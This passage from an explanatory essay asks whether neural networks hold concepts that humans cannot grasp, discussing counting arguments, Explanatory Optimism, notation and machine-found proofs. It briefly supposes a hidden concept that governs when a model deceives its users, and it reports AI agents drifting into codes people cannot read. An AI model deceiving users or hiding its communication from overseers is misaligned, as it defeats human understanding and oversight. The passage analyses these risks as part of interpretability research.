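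Pierucci and colleagues expect concepts closed to human minds to be more likely where human language has less influence on training. They cite experiments in which AI agents invented their own codes while learning to cooperate. The agents did their task almost perfectly, but people could make little sense of their messages. In another experiment, agents that began with ordinary language drifted away from it when they were rewarded only for success at a task. But an unreadable code can express familiar distinctions. A message that looks like nonsense might mean "blue square", which people could understand from a translation without learning a new concept.

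### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical reason to think that language can't capture every possible distinction. Call any way of sorting a network's internal states into two groups a property. If activations could take infinitely many values, a theorem of Georg Cantor's implies that even an endless list could not include every property. But an endless list could include every finite description, starting with the shortest, so some properties would have no finite description.

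Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so a network has a finite number of states, N. A property divides these states into those that have it and those that don't, so there are 2^N possible properties. Because N is finite, every property has a description, but most of these descriptions are far too long to be useful.

Ten light switches also have more properties than people can describe. They have 1,024 possible settings and therefore 2^1024 properties, or about 10^308, one for each set of settings. There are only about 2^700 strings of up to 100 characters of plain English text, so fewer than one in 10^97 of these properties has a description that short. An electrician still understands the switches completely, because almost none of the properties has anything to do with how they work. The same count applies to any object with many possible states, so neural networks are not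 special in this respect.

The argument's second weakness is that nearly all the properties it counts are ones that a model could not use. A model's weights, together with the code that runs it, are a finite description of everything it computes. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart has 67 million weights, which take up about 1.1 billion bits at 16 bits each. Anyone could specify a distinction that this model makes by giving the weights and where in the network to look, so the model cannot make any distinction whose shortest description is much longer than 1.1 billion bits. A typical property of a layer with 1,000 16-bit numbers would take about 2^16,000 bits to describe.

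A description a billion bits long is still useless to a person. But the difficulty there is its length, so the question is again whether a capable model has a short and faithful explanation. Counting can't show that a model uses a concept nobody could grasp even though its description is short enough to read. Pierucci and colleagues do not claim that it can. They write that most of the properties they count are not representations, and they leave the rest to experiments.

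### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide a model's concepts into those people already share, those people could learn with effort or a good explanation, and alien concepts, which people could never understand. Under the strong form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, alien concepts play no important part in a model's behaviour. Under the weak form, people can still understand most of what is important.

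They offer the principle only as a conjecture, but explain why it matters to their field. If models contain many important alien concepts, researchers will run into obstacles that no method can remove. People could learn whatever machines discover if the principle is true, but otherwise they may have to live in a world built on knowledge that nobody has. These consequences are good reasons to investigate the principle, but they aren't evidence that it is true.

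Gauderis and colleagues, who include Ayonrinde, support the weak form with the intuition that the regularities a model uses to do a task are often the same ones people use to understand it. For example, the networks that learned modular addition placed numbers on circles, much as a mathematician might. The intuition is also plausible for language models, because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. It is less convincing for a system such as AlphaFold, which learned about proteins from data that people understand poorly.

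The principle covers only intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which nobody has defined. If the class is just the intelligences that humans can understand, the strong form is true by definition and gives no reason for optimism about understanding any particular model. If membership depends on something like a model's size or speed, the strong form could well be false.

The weak form also needs a way to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest using the share of variance that people can explain. But if one alien concept determined when a model deceived its users, people might explain 99% of the variance and still not understand when the model would deceive them.

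### Notation, instruments and other people

What people can understand depends on the tools they think with. Few people can multiply 48 by 19 in their heads, but almost anyone who has been to school can get 912 with a pencil. Multiplying the same numbers written as XLVIII and XIX is much harder, because Roman numerals don't line up in columns of tens and units.

Linear algebra is a more striking example because it lets people reason about spaces that nobody can picture. Mathematicians developed most of it in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and first-year university students now learn it. To find the angle between two directions in four-dimensional space, a student multiplies their matching entries, adds the results and divides by both lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle. For (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1), the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 and both lengths are 2, so the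 cosine is 2 ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.5 and the angle is 60 degrees.

The space in this example has four dimensions, but the same method works in 1,000. Researchers rely on it whenever they describe a feature of a network as a direction. Someone who saw a network's activations in 1700 would have lacked this way of thinking about them. Human brains have hardly changed since then, so people could always have learned linear algebra, even though nobody knew it for almost all of human history. People's lack of a concept is therefore weak evidence that they can't acquire it.

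But history, including the example of linear algebra, can't show that every possible concept is open to people. It records only the concepts that people managed to learn, so any that are closed to them would be missing.

Instruments also extend what people can distinguish. A camera that turns ultraviolet light into visible colours lets a botanist sort flowers by their ultraviolet patterns, though she still can't see ultraviolet as an insect does. Words may have a similar effect. Pierucci and colleagues cite research showing that names can change how well people tell unfamiliar textures apart by touch. Teaching can help even without names, if the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's plans did learn new concepts from them.

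Dividing the work of understanding a concept among many people helps most when the concept has parts. No single engineer understands every detail of an airliner, but a team of engineers can build and repair one because each needs to know only what the other parts do. If a machine concept depended on how thousands of variables interact, and no group of them had a separate function, a team would have no good way to divide it. Each member could study some of the variables without learning anything about the concept.

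Tools extend human understanding only if the person still does some of the thinking. An engineer who can answer questions about a machine concept only by asking another AI system has access to the answers, but she relies on that system as people might rely on Burge's mathematical genius. If she can answer new questions after she switches the system off, she has learned something from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow memory devices and cognitive tools but do not distinguish between relying on a tool and learning from it. Without that distinction, Explanatory Optimism could come true simply because people left all the understanding to their tools.

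### Telling a closed concept from an unlearned one

If even one person learns a concept, applies it correctly to new cases and can use it to predict what the model will do, that shows the concept is open to humans. No number of failures can show that a concept is closed, since a better teacher, notation or experiment might have succeeded. The tests that Pierucci and colleagues propose can't show this either, because they look for a stable representation that the available methods can't explain well, which describes an unlearned concept just as well as a closed one. The researchers say they don't aim to declare anything permanently unknowable, and they hope that measuring a representation will often be a first step towards understanding it.

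Gauderis and colleagues suggest another sign of failure. They propose rewriting a model as simpler parts that together do the same thing. Their measure of length counts parts as shorter if people find them easier to interpret. If no rewriting makes the model shorter by this measure, they say, optimism has failed for that model. But researchers can only know that they haven't found such a rewriting. The theory of Kolmogorov complexity shows that no general method can prove that a shorter description doesn't exist. The measure must also reflect what people find easy, which can change when they learn something like linear algebra.

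People understand both primes and dogs, so they know that dogs will never learn about primes. They can't make the same comparison for concepts that are closed to them. A machine might be able to, if it had such a concept and also knew a great deal about how people learn. People couldn't directly check its claim that the concept was beyond them, but they could test its judgement on easier cases. For example, they could ask it to predict which of 100 new concepts a group of students would fail to learn in a month. If its predictions were usually right, people would have some reason to trust its predictions about harder concepts.

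Researchers could also measure how much longer a concept takes to learn as the number of variables it relates increases. Suppose a concept that relates five variables takes ten hours to learn, and each further variable doubles the time. A concept that relates 30 variables would then take about 335 million hours, or 38,000 years. That would be good evidence that people could not learn the concept in that form, though it would not rule out a new notation that combined the 30 variables into three.

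Mathematics may be the fairest test, because a machine's proof is written out in full, with no concepts hidden in activations. Pierucci and colleagues describe two results from 2026. An OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture connected with Paul Erdős's unit-distance problem, and outside mathematicians then checked and analysed its argument. In September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had together solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets software check each step.

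Software can confirm that such a proof is correct even if nobody understands it. If mathematicians learn to explain its main ideas and use them on other problems, those ideas were open to humans. If they can follow every line but still cannot do so, that is some evidence of a concept closed to human minds. The evidence would strengthen slowly, because mathematicians have sometimes needed decades to find a clear explanation of another person's proof.
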